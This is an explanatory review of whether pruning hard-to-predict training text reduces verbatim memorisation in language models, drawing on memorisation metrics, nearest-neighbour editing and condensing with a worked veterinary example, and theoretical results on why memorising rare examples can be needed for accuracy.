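# Does removing unpredictable training examples reduce verbatim memorisation in language models, and what does it cost in accuracy?

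## The question and the measures it depends on

Verbatim memorisation is the word-for-word reproduction of training text by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It matters most when the text is private or under copyright, such as a phone number from an email or pages of a novel. One way to reduce it is to clean the training text beforehand. A simple method scores each training example by how well the rest of the data predicts it, removes the examples with the worst scores, and trains the model on what remains. The hope is that the model will repeat less text word for word without losing accuracy. A model can get a predictable passage right from general patterns, but it seems able to get an unpredictable one right only by storing it. A similar method has long been used for nearest-neighbour classifiers, programs that label a new case by looking up similar stored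 ones. Their designers delete stored examples that neighbouring examples misclassify.

An experiment on this proposal has to measure repetition and accuracy on the same model, because damaging a model can also reduce how much it repeats. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads, which are parts of the network, in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model. This is a form of pruning, but unlike data pruning it doesn't leave examples out of the training set. Choosing the heads at random cut the number of training passages that the model reproduced from a 16-token start from 5,590 to 140, but raised perplexity, a measure of error on ordinary text, from 10.08 to 146.82. Choosing heads that the model could spare cut the number of passages only to 315, but lowered perplexity to 9.16. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language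 Models* (2024) gives another reason to measure both outcomes, because its experiments suggest that verbatim memorisation is closely tied to a model's general quality, and that attempts to unlearn memorised text tend either to fail or to damage the model.

Few studies report both memorisation and accuracy. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pruned web text by perplexity and trained new models on the remainder, which is close to removing unpredictable examples, but it tested the models on prediction and language tasks, not on how much training text they repeated. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) removed text, trained again and measured both repetition and accuracy, but it removed passages that a classifier expected the model to memorise, which are not necessarily the unpredictable ones.

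### How a language model learns to predict text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while a long German compound such as *Energieinhalt* takes three. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

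Training repeats this prediction over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens and computes its probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. As the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains, an algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. If the true next token is "all", with a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If it were a token with a probability of 0.08, the loss would be 2.5. Learning a general pattern and storing the passage both lower the loss, and the objective does not favour either. Pretraining is the first and largest round of this training, and fine-tuning is a later round on a smaller collection of text.

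Perplexity turns the loss on a whole passage into one figure. For a passage x of T tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Suppose that a model gives the four tokens of a short passage the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token were instead a rare surname with a probability of 1/2048, the perplexity would rise to 16, even though the other three probabilities are unchanged. High perplexity can therefore come from one rare name in an ordinary sentence as well as from a page of gibberish.

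Scoring training text before the main training run requires an existing model, called the reference model, and the scores depend on what that model was trained on. If it was trained on the passage it is scoring, a low perplexity may mean that it memorised the passage, not that the passage is predictable from other text. Marion and colleagues avoided this problem for the reference models they trained on web text themselves by using a part of the collection that did not overlap with the part to be pruned. Borkar and colleagues took their scores from the pretrained model they were about to fine-tune, which is convenient, but one of their six datasets, a collection of books called PG-19, is part of the Pile, the public text collection on which one of their base models, Pythia, had already been trained. They did exclude passages that a base model could already reproduce verbatim when they trained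 and tested their classifier.

### Testing for word-for-word repetition

In the usual test, the model is given the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and generates the next 50 by greedy decoding, which means that it outputs the most probable token at every step. If all 50 match the original, the passage counts as memorised. The memorisation rate is the share of tested passages that match. The prompt and continuation lengths vary between studies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens for each, and questions whether such a strict cut-off gives a robust definition of memorisation.

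*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A passage is *discoverably* memorised if the model completes it when prompted with its true beginning. It is *extractably* memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Testing for discoverable memorisation requires the training data, which an outsider trying to extract text usually lacks. The paper's own experiments on open models used five-token snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, with no intended connection to the text that came out. Testing for discoverable memorisation is more practical for judging a change to the training set, since whoever prunes the data has access to it.

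Greedy decoding can miss passages that a model would often reproduce under random sampling, so it is doubtful that discoverable memorisation measured this way is an upper bound on what a model has memorised, as Nasr and colleagues describe it. For example, a model might give 49 tokens of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining token 0.4, with a rival at 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the rival, so the passage fails the test. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, as deployed systems commonly do, it will produce the exact passage about one time in four, and has a 94% chance of producing it at least once in ten attempts. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes counting a passage when the probability that it appears at least once in n attempts is p or more, and finds that a single greedy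 attempt gives lower rates than this measure, even for modest n and p.

Errors in the other direction come from text that a model can predict without having memorised it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without having stored that string. How often such errors occur depends on the length of the continuation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, prompted the model OLMo 2 32B with the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single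 passage that turned out to have been in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore usually evidence of memorisation in encyclopedia prose, but it might not be in licence notices and other boilerplate.

Text placed before the prompt also affects whether a passage counts as memorised. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored 50,000 web passages with and without an extra document before the prefix. The extra document moved some passages below the study's extraction threshold and a smaller number above it, mostly passages that were already near the threshold. Results varied less with longer prefixes. A fall in the memorisation rate is therefore informative only if the figures before and after come from the same test, with the same lengths and prompts.

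### What training on a passage adds

The match test cannot tell whether a model repeats a passage because that passage was in the training set. Counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) defined for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, asks exactly this:

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

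They measure performance by per-token accuracy, the share of tokens in x for which the model's most probable guess, given the true preceding text, is right. They trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, because leaving out one document at a time and retraining would take far too much compute. For every document, they then compared the models that had seen it with those that had not. This still takes a lot of compute, and *TRAP* (2026) notes that two models, trained in the same way on complementary halves of the data, give an unbiased though noisy estimate.

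The proposal ranks examples by held-out predictability, which is average performance without x. Perplexity under a reference model not trained on x approximates this with little computation. The ranking therefore uses only one of the two terms in the formula for mem(x), and three invented passages illustrate what this leaves out.

| Invented passage | Accuracy when trained with it | Accuracy when trained without it | mem(x) |
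|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled log file | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| News report of a one-off event | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Standard licence notice | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The log file and the news report have the same held-out predictability, so a filter that uses this measure deletes both or keeps both. Deleting the news report removes a good deal of memorisation, but deleting the log file removes almost none, because the model could not learn it anyway. Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern among the hardest texts in their data.

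The filter still has some justification, because any passage with a high mem(x) must have low held-out predictability. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so mem(x) is at most 1 minus the accuracy without x. For the licence notice, that limit is 0.05. A filter that deletes enough unpredictable text will therefore remove the passages with high mem(x), along with much text that was never memorised.

No such ceiling applies to verbatim repetition. A model passes the greedy 50-token test exactly when its top guess is right at all 50 positions. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy on the licence notice would get a given 50-token stretch entirely right about 22% of the time. With 85% accuracy on the news report, the chance would be about 3 in 10,000. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would differ, but it is clear enough that the licence notice is the most likely passage to be reproduced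 word for word. It also has the lowest mem(x) in the table, and the filter leaves it in.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the counterfactual comparison counts too much as memorisation. A model that never sees a passage may keep improving on it for many passes through the remaining data, because it is learning the language. Their alternative measure, contextual memorisation, counts a passage as memorised only once the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that a model reaches without training on it. They think the ordinary counterfactual gap instead measures the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. The attacker already has the text and learns only that the model trained on it, but this may be harmful enough if the text is a list of patients at a clinic.

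### What counts as accuracy

The most common measure is held-out perplexity, which applies the formula above to the finished model on text kept out of its training. Marion and colleagues used 266 million tokens from the same web snapshot as their training data, and Borkar and colleagues used 10,000 sequences from the same domain as theirs. Studies usually report benchmark scores as well. Marion and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models on six classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Borkar and colleagues ran five benchmarks without further training, including LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage.

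Accuracy on rare cases is the measure that matters most for this proposal, and neither study reports it separately. Text that is hard to predict from the rest of the data includes noise, which is wrong or meaningless, and exceptions, which are correct but don't follow the pattern of most similar examples, such as an irregular verb or an unusual symptom of a common disease. A filter based on held-out predictability removes both, and average accuracy may barely change. If rare cases make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 20%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points, which many experimenters would attribute to chance.

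## How nearest-neighbour editing and condensing choose what to delete

A nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest kind of stored-instance memory. It keeps its labelled training examples and does almost nothing with them until a new case arrives. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers 2nd Edition (with Python examples)* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) divides classification into two stages. The program finds the k stored examples closest to the new case, then gives the case the label that most of them have. If the examples have a single numerical feature, such as weight, the distance is the difference between two numbers. With k = 1, the program copies the label of the closest example, so one mislabelled example produces a wrong answer for every new case closest to it.

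This crude rule is fairly accurate. Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, cite a 1967 result by Cover and Hart that, given unlimited examples, the error rate with k = 1 is at most twice that of the best possible rule, which uses the true probability of each label for every input. But storing every example makes the search slow and keeps any mistakes in the data. Condensing was meant to speed up the search and editing to remove the mistakes, and they delete nearly opposite sets of examples.

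### The steps of each procedure

Hart (1968), in *The condensed nearest neighbor rule*, introduced condensing. Angiulli (2007), in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification*, describes Hart's procedure with two bins, S and T:

1. Put the first training example in S and all the others in T.
2. Go through T, classifying each example by its single nearest neighbour in S. Whenever the answer is wrong, move the example to S.
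3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass moves nothing. Keep S and discard T.

Unless two examples have identical features but different labels, S now classifies the whole original training set correctly, a property called consistency. The idea is that misclassified examples tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where more stored examples are needed, while examples deep inside a class are redundant. S is not necessarily the smallest consistent subset, which is computationally intractable to find. The contents of S also depend on the order of the examples.

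Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, proposed editing:

1. For each example, find its K nearest neighbours among all the other examples.
2. Mark the example if the majority label among those neighbours differs from its own.
3. After checking every example, delete all the marked ones together.
4. Classify new cases by the single nearest example that remains.

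Wilson preferred K = 3 for the first step. The deletions happen together at the end, so the order of the examples does not affect the result, apart from random tie-breaking.

### Ten records worked by hand

Suppose a veterinary clinic wants to tell cats from dogs by weight alone, and has ten records. One is a Yorkshire terrier, correctly labelled but as light as a cat. Another is a 23 kg dog that someone entered as a cat. One cat appears twice.

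| Weight (kg) | Recorded label | Remark | Editing, K = 3 | Condensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | cat | | keeps | keeps |
| 3.3 | cat | | keeps | drops |
| 3.9 | dog | terrier, a true exception | deletes | keeps |
| 4.3 | cat | | keeps | keeps |
| 4.3 | cat | second copy of the same record | keeps | drops |
| 18 | dog | | keeps | keeps |
| 20 | dog | | keeps | drops |
| 23 | cat | really a dog, mislabelled | deletes | keeps |
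| 27 | dog | | keeps | keeps |
| 29 | dog | | keeps | drops |

Editing finds each record's three nearest neighbours and marks the record for deletion if most of them have a different label. The terrier's neighbours are the two 4.3 kg entries and the 3.3 kg cat, all labelled "cat", so editing marks it. The mislabelled record's neighbours are dogs of 20, 27 and 18 kg, so editing marks it too. The 3.3 kg cat has the terrier as a neighbour, but its other two neighbours are cats, so it stays. Every other ordinary record also has at least two neighbours with its own label. Editing deletes two records, one mislabelled and one correctly labelled, and the calculation can't distinguish between them.

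Condensing here takes the records in order of weight. The 3.0 kg cat goes into S first. It classifies the 3.3 kg cat correctly, so that cat stays in T, but it misclassifies the terrier, which moves to S. The terrier is now the nearest stored record to the first 4.3 kg cat, so that cat moves too. Its copy then has a perfect match in S and stays in T. The 18 kg dog moves and the 20 kg dog stays. The mislabelled record moves, and because it is now the nearest stored record to the 27 kg dog, that dog moves too. The 29 kg dog stays. A second pass moves nothing. Six records remain, including both odd ones, and the four deleted are all ordinary.

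If condensing starts from the heaviest record instead, it keeps the 3.3, 20 and 29 kg animals in place of the 3.0, 18 and 27 kg ones. The terrier and the mislabelled dog stay in S under any order, because every consistent subset of these records must include both. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) write in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* that condensing tends to memorise exceptions and boundary cases, while editing keeps examples from deep within each class.

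Condensing can make an error worse. In the full memory, the mislabelled record determines the answer for animals between 21.5 and 25 kg. After condensing drops the 20 kg dog, that range starts at 20.5 kg, so a new 21 kg dog, which the full memory would have classified correctly, is classified as a cat. *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Wilson and Martinez, 2000) gives this as one of two reasons why condensing works badly on noisy data. The other is that ordinary examples near a wrong one often have to be kept to limit its effect, as the 27 kg dog is here.

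### What Wilson proved

Wilson's convergence result describes an edited memory as the number of examples grows without limit. Take one point in the feature space, such as one particular weight. Let p be the probability that a case there belongs to class 1, and φ the probability that most of its K nearest neighbours do. An example of class 1 near that point survives editing with probability φ, and an example of class 2 with probability 1 − φ. Among the survivors, the share belonging to class 1 is therefore

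p′ = pφ / ( pφ + (1 − p)(1 − φ) )

If 80% of animals at some weight are dogs, and K = 1, then φ is also 0.8 and p′ is 0.94, so editing has pushed the stored labels towards the local majority. At this weight, a classifier that copies the nearest label would be wrong 32% of the time without editing, 23.5% with K = 1 editing, and 21.7% with K = 3 editing. The best possible rule, which always answers "dog", is wrong 20% of the time.

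Wilson proved that the error rate of the edited classifier converges to the average of these local values. This limit is higher than the best possible error rate, by a factor of at most 1.20 for K = 1, 1.149 for K = 3 and 1.066 for K = 20. In one of the paper's examples, where the best possible rule makes two or three errors in a hundred decisions, the classifier edited with K = 3 makes about 10% more errors. Wilson estimated that telling the two rules apart reliably would take about 100,000 decisions.

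The difficult part of the proof is showing that some example always survives close to the new case. Deletions are not independent, since one example can be a neighbour of many others. Wilson fitted about √N small, non-overlapping spheres around the new case, where N is the number of examples. As N grows, each sphere almost certainly contains an example together with all K of its neighbours, so deletions in different spheres don't affect each other. The chance that editing deletes all of these examples therefore falls to zero. Wagner (1973) later found a shorter argument in *Convergence of the edited nearest neighbor*.

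The result requires that the examples come independently from the same distribution as the new cases, that the feature values are bounded, and that the probability density of each class is continuous, except perhaps at points that have no chance of occurring. The last condition matters for exceptions. If terriers really do outnumber cats in a narrow band around 3.9 kg, then with unlimited records the band would fill with terriers, which would have each other as neighbours and survive, but if there is only one terrier on file, editing deletes it. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that editing will keep a kind of case with only one or two examples in the data, and it doesn't specify how much data would be enough.

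### Repeated editing and track records

Tomek (1976), in *An Experiment with the Edited Nearest-Neighbor Rule*, tried two ways of extending Wilson's procedure. The first was to repeat it until no more examples were deleted. The second, "all k-NN", tests each example against its nearest neighbour, then against its two nearest, and so on up to k, and deletes it if most of the neighbours in any of these tests have a different label.

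Tomek generated two classes of points on a line from bell curves with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 5. They overlap so much that even the best possible rule would misclassify about 34% of cases. Averaged over repeated runs with 50 to 2,000 points per class, all k-NN did best, followed by repeated editing, one round of editing and the unedited memory. Performance got somewhat worse as the samples grew, which Tomek had not expected and could not explain.

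There was no proof to go with the experiment. Wilson's theorem needs independent examples, and after one round the examples are no longer independent, because each one's survival depended on the labels around it. Tomek could show only what would follow if Wilson's formula continued to hold. In that case, each round at least squares the ratio of minority to majority labels at any given point. Where 30% of cases belong to the minority class, for example, repeated editing with K = 1 would reduce their share of the memory to 15.5% after one round, 3.3% after two and 0.1% after three. This is good for a classifier that has to give one answer per point, but the memory no longer contains any sign that the minority cases exist. (On the ten clinic records, a second round deletes nothing.)

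Aha and colleagues took a different approach. Their IB2 algorithm goes through the training examples once and stores only those that the current memory misclassifies, much like Hart's procedure, so it collects noise. In a test with 250 training examples and 10% noise, 20 of the 76 examples it stored were noisy. IB3 adds a record of how well each stored example predicts later ones:

1. For each new training example, find the nearest stored example that already counts as acceptable. If none does yet, pick a stored example at random.
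2. If its label differs from that of the new example, store the new example.
3. Update the record of every stored example at least as close to the new one as the example found in step 1, counting a success if its label matches and a failure if it doesn't.
4. Drop any stored example whose record is significantly poor.

Only acceptable examples classify new cases once training is over. To decide whether a record is good or poor, IB3 compares the example's success rate with the frequency of its class, putting a confidence interval around each. Wilson and Martinez give the formula for the ends of the interval:

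( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For the success rate, p is the proportion of correct predictions and n is the number of attempts. For the class frequency, p is the class's share of the training examples so far and n is the number of those examples. The value of z sets the confidence level. IB3 accepts an example when its success interval lies entirely above the class interval at 90% confidence, and drops it when the success interval lies entirely below the class interval at 75%. Aha and colleagues followed one example that had been right in 46% of 53 attempts, in a class that made up 12% of 250 training examples. The lower end of its success interval was about 35% and the upper end of the class interval was about 16%, so it was accepted.

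On the test data where IB2 had stored 20 noisy examples, IB3 ended up using 25 examples, none of them noisy. But IB3 also drops exceptions quickly. With the usual two-sided 75% interval, and a class that makes up half of the first hundred examples, IB3 drops an example after two failures without a success. It would drop the terrier after two cats of about the same weight. Aha and colleagues acknowledge that IB3 cannot distinguish noise from a genuine group with few examples.

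Wilson's editing deletes an example that its neighbours predict badly, whereas IB3 deletes one that is a bad predictor of its neighbours. The two tests usually agree on a lone exception, but only Wilson's corresponds to held-out predictability, the score in the proposal for language models.

### Why copies escape editing

Wilson's procedure leaves out the example under test, but not copies of it. Suppose the clinic's mislabelled record also appears twice. With K = 1, each copy's nearest neighbour is the other copy, at distance zero and with the same wrong label, so both survive. In general, if K is odd and all the other neighbours disagree, an example survives once it has (K + 3)/2 copies in total, which is two for K = 1, three for K = 3 and four for K = 5. Wilson's theorem doesn't cover data sets with copies, because it assumes independent draws from a continuous density, which never coincide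 exactly.

Raising K to 3 would delete both copies of the mislabelled record, but it would also delete the terrier and all four ordinary dogs, leaving only cats. The ordinary dogs would be deleted because each has both copies among its three nearest neighbours. A larger clinic with more dogs at similar weights would not lose all of them, but editing would still count each copy as separate evidence, although a copy adds no information about which label is right. IB3 also does this, counting every later copy of a stored example as a success for that example.

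Condensing, by contrast, keeps at most one copy of an example, because once one copy is in S, any other has a perfect match there and is never added. Deduplication also removes the extra copies, but condensing goes on to drop examples that merely resemble a stored one. Both remove what the rest of the data already supplies, so deduplication is a mild form of condensing. It is not a mild form of editing, because editing removes examples that the rest of the data contradicts, and a copy never contradicts its original.

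The order of the steps therefore matters. With the mislabelled record entered twice, editing with K = 1 and then deduplicating leaves one copy of it in the memory. If deduplication comes first, the record no longer has its copy as its nearest neighbour, and editing deletes it. The 4.3 kg cat also loses its copy, which makes the terrier its nearest neighbour, so editing with K = 1 deletes that cat too, while editing with K = 3 keeps it.

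The order matters even more for full condensing, which Angiulli suggests combining with Wilson's editing when the data are noisy. On the original ten records, editing with K = 3 and then condensing leaves two, the 3.0 kg cat and the 18 kg dog, which classify all the ordinary animals correctly. Condensing first leaves the six records in the table but removes the ordinary neighbours that agreed with them. Most of each record's neighbours now have the opposite label, so editing deletes all six.

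### From labels to text

Training text for a language model has no class labels, but at each position the preceding tokens correspond to the features and the next token to the label. It would be much too strict to call a position misclassified whenever a model trained without the passage gives some other token the highest probability. For example, if the likeliest token after "So long and thanks for" is "all", with a true probability of only 0.44, more than half of all genuine continuations would fail. The usual substitute is the perplexity of the whole passage under a reference model that did not train on it, so a passage counts as misclassified if the model predicts its tokens badly on average.

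Wilson's procedure deletes every example that disagrees with the majority of its neighbours, so the rule itself determines how many are deleted. Perplexity only ranks passages, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Because perplexity is averaged over the whole passage, a passage with one wrong date can score as well as its correct version, while a page of accurate but unusual prose scores badly.

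A more serious problem is that a language model has to learn the probabilities themselves, while a classifier only has to find the most probable label. Exaggerating the majority therefore does a classifier no harm and often helps it. Suppose one token follows a context 80% of the time and another follows it 20% of the time. If Wilson's procedure with K = 1 were applied to the individual positions, the proportions in the remaining text would be 94% and 6%. A model that learned those proportions exactly would have an average loss of 0.62 on the original text, compared with 0.50 for a model that learned the true ones. The same change that reduced the classifier's error from 32% to 23.5% therefore makes the language model worse. Deleting whole passages is less precise, and the size of the effect would differ, but it also favours text that is already common.

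Labels also provide a check that is independent of the features. A record's weight determines its neighbours, and editing then compares its label with theirs. A 70 kg mastiff's record would be far from all the others at the clinic, but editing would keep it because two of its three nearest neighbours would be dogs. A passage of text has to serve as both features and label. Cunningham and Delany describe a distance measure that treats two documents as close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. A classifier can use this distance to find neighbours and then compare labels, but without labels only the distance is left. Perplexity is a measure of the same type, since an ideal compressor based on the reference model would need more space for a passage with higher perplexity. A page in a rarely written language scores badly because little else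 resembles it, even if nothing contradicts it. A perplexity filter therefore deletes isolated examples that editing would have kept, as well as the noise and the exceptions.

Copies cause the same problem here. A reference model that has not trained on a passage may have trained on a copy of it, and will then give the passage a low perplexity, however strange it is. Marion and colleagues used separate parts of a collection for the reference model and for pruning, but this does not prevent the problem by itself, since copies can fall in both parts. The filter measures how well the rest of the data predicts a passage only if the reference model has trained on neither the passage nor its copies, which requires deduplicating across the whole collection before scoring.

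## Theory: when forgetting rare examples must cost accuracy

Suppose a clinic has only one small terrier on file. Editing deletes that record because it is the only one of its kind. The effect on accuracy depends on how many more small terriers the clinic will see, and one record is little evidence of that. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) builds a theory of classification on this uncertainty. In this theory, if the data contain enough kinds of rare case, any learner that doesn't fit the examples it has seen only once makes more errors than necessary, even though many of those examples are useless.

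### The cost of an unfitted singleton

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from particular angles, and assumes that all members of a subpopulation share a label. The learner isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation. A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, others like it will probably appear later, so remembering the label helps accuracy. If the subpopulation is far rarer, remembering the label gains almost nothing. The learner can't distinguish these cases because it has seen only one example in each.

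In its simplest form, the theorem is

expected error ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[m]

Here m is the number of singletons that the trained model labels wrongly, and opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach from the same amount of data. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that supplied exactly one of the n examples:

τ₁ = E[ α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ] / E[ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

where α is a subpopulation's frequency, and the averages run over the frequencies that subpopulations can have. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, and the extra α in the numerator turns this into an average frequency. The model assumes that frequencies are independent of labels, so each mistake on a singleton costs τ₁ on average.

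One of Feldman's examples has two equally likely labels and two kinds of subpopulation. Half of all cases come from 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. A training set of n = 1,000 examples will contain about 184 singletons (the only example from their subpopulation) of the more common kind and 500 of the rarer kind. The average frequency of the subpopulations behind these 684 singletons, τ₁, is about 0.00027. A learner that ignores all the singletons and guesses will get 342 wrong, raising its error rate about 9 percentage points above the minimum. A learner that somehow knew which 500 were the rarer kind and ignored only those would lose only 0.025 points.

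The theorem also applies to filtering, because deleting examples and training on the rest is a learning algorithm, so the bound holds if the resulting model mislabels the deleted singletons. Feldman works out a more realistic case with n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Each unfitted singleton then adds about 0.47/n to the expected error, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally common classes and the rest of the data gives no clue to a singleton's label, a prediction made without the singleton is right one time in ten, so a filter based on held-out predictability deletes about nine singletons in ten. The error rate then rises by about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, from a minimum of about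 15%.

### What the cost depends on

The loss comes almost entirely from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that this loss becomes negligible if the frequencies have a wide enough gap. Suppose that half of n = 50,000 examples are one-off cases that will practically never recur, and that every other subpopulation is common enough to supply about 25 examples or more. Ignoring all the one-off cases then adds at most 1/n to the error rate.

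More data of the same kind also reduces the loss of accuracy. Feldman considers a learner for which adding an example to the training set raises the chance of labelling that example correctly by at most 0.5. With 5,000 subpopulations and ten classes, this limit lowers the learner's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points with 10,000 training examples and 1.5 with 50,000. If two equally varied groups of patients supply 10,000 and 50,000 records to the same model, the smaller group therefore loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one.

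Labelling errors weaken the argument for fitting singletons but don't remove it. Feldman multiplies the accuracy lost by not fitting them by a margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If these are 80% and 5%, the loss is three quarters of what it would be with perfect labels. Storing a wrong label can do harm when the labels around it are correct, because the neighbours already reveal the right answer. On this theory, editing should delete the clinic's 23 kg "cat", which belongs with the large dogs, but should keep the terrier if small terriers are common enough.

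Feldman cites some experimental support from differential privacy, which covers training methods that limit how much any one example can change a model. Classifiers for photographs of house numbers reached 82.7% accuracy with such a method and 92.8% without it. These methods add random noise, which can harm common cases too, so the gap is only weak evidence about rare ones. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory more directly by removing memorised images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also help a model by letting it combine what it has stored from several of them.

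Feldman's theorem is about predicting labels. It requires that fitting one example changes the predictions for other members of its subpopulation, and if this effect is weak, less accuracy is lost by not fitting the example. A nearest-neighbour classifier fully meets the condition when subpopulations are well separated, because one stored example then determines the label for its whole subpopulation. It is less clear what the condition means for text. A model that learns from a leaflet that a drug can cause a rash will do better on other text about the drug, but being able to recite the leaflet adds little. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that deleting the only passages on a subject will reduce accuracy, but it doesn't establish that a model must be able to recite those passages to learn from them.

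### When irrelevant details have to be stored too

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) give a result closer to verbatim memorisation in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They construct tasks in which any sufficiently accurate model must retain most of the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

One of the tasks is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has an identifier and a random string of d bits. A training example is the identifier followed by the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point, and its label is the next bit. Random errors flip some of the bits. In a test case, the model must predict the next bit after another beginning of the same string, usually cut off at a different point.

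A learner with only one example of a string doesn't know where the test case will stop, so any bit could be the answer. The earlier bits are no help in predicting the later ones, because the string is random. Nor can the learner tell the flipped bits from the true ones, so it has to store both. For one string without flipped bits, a model whose error rate is within ε of the best possible must retain at least

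(d + 1)/2 · (1 − h(2ε))

bits of information about the example. Here (d + 1)/2 is the average length of an example including its label, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. If d is 1,000 and the model is within 1 percentage point of the best error rate, it must retain about 430 of some 500 bits. Within 5 points, it must still retain about 266.

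On this task, an accurate model will also repeat most of a training example that it has seen only once. When the model receives the string's identifier and generates the rest bit by bit, its best guess at each position is the bit in the training example, whether or not that bit was flipped. Deleting the singletons would prevent this repetition but make the model less accurate. If the subpopulations are equally common and there are as many examples as subpopulations, about 37% of the subpopulations appear exactly once. About half of the test questions on these ask for a bit that the training example contained. Without the example, the model has to guess, which adds about 9 percentage points to the error rate if no bits are flipped.

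The second task is to identify which cluster an example belongs to. Each cluster fixes the values of a few binary features, and the others are random. A learner given only one example from a cluster can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to retain much of the random part as well. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data of this kind and then tried to reconstruct the singletons by querying the classifiers. On average they recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits. The theorems don't guarantee that recovery is possible, because they show only that the information is in the model, and an attacker might have no practical way to extract it.

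Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are very artificial. They call the independence of the subpopulations a significant simplification for natural language, where the start of a sentence helps to predict its end and one article about a disease helps with the next. They also match the number of examples to the number of subpopulations. With twice as many examples, the share of singletons falls from 37% to about 14%, and with enough examples there are none. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the result applies to more typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds memorisation necessary for some high-dimensional binary data, but in a setting where the learner has a single relevant example.

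Brown and colleagues think that weaker versions of their result would hold without independence, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information that the learner can't tell apart. Some real text fits this description well. The only report of a rare drug reaction may also contain the patient's age and the date of admission, and a model can't determine from that one report that only the reaction will matter later.

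### When the model cannot store everything

Both theories compare a learner with the best possible one, which has as much storage as it needs. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) considers language models whose training facts contain more information than the models can store. It finds that training on fewer facts can then increase the number that a model gets right. Feldman is an author of all three papers, and the results are compatible.

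A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can store a million bits, and each fact has 1,024 equally likely answers, so storing it takes 10 bits. The model has room for 100,000 facts, but its training text contains 200,000. It could store half of them completely and nothing about the rest, for an accuracy of about 50%. Or it could store 5 bits about every fact, which would narrow each one down to 32 answers, for an accuracy of about 3%. The average loss is 5 bits per fact either way, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the first solution. If someone removes 100,000 facts from the text, the model can store all the others and get half of the original list right.

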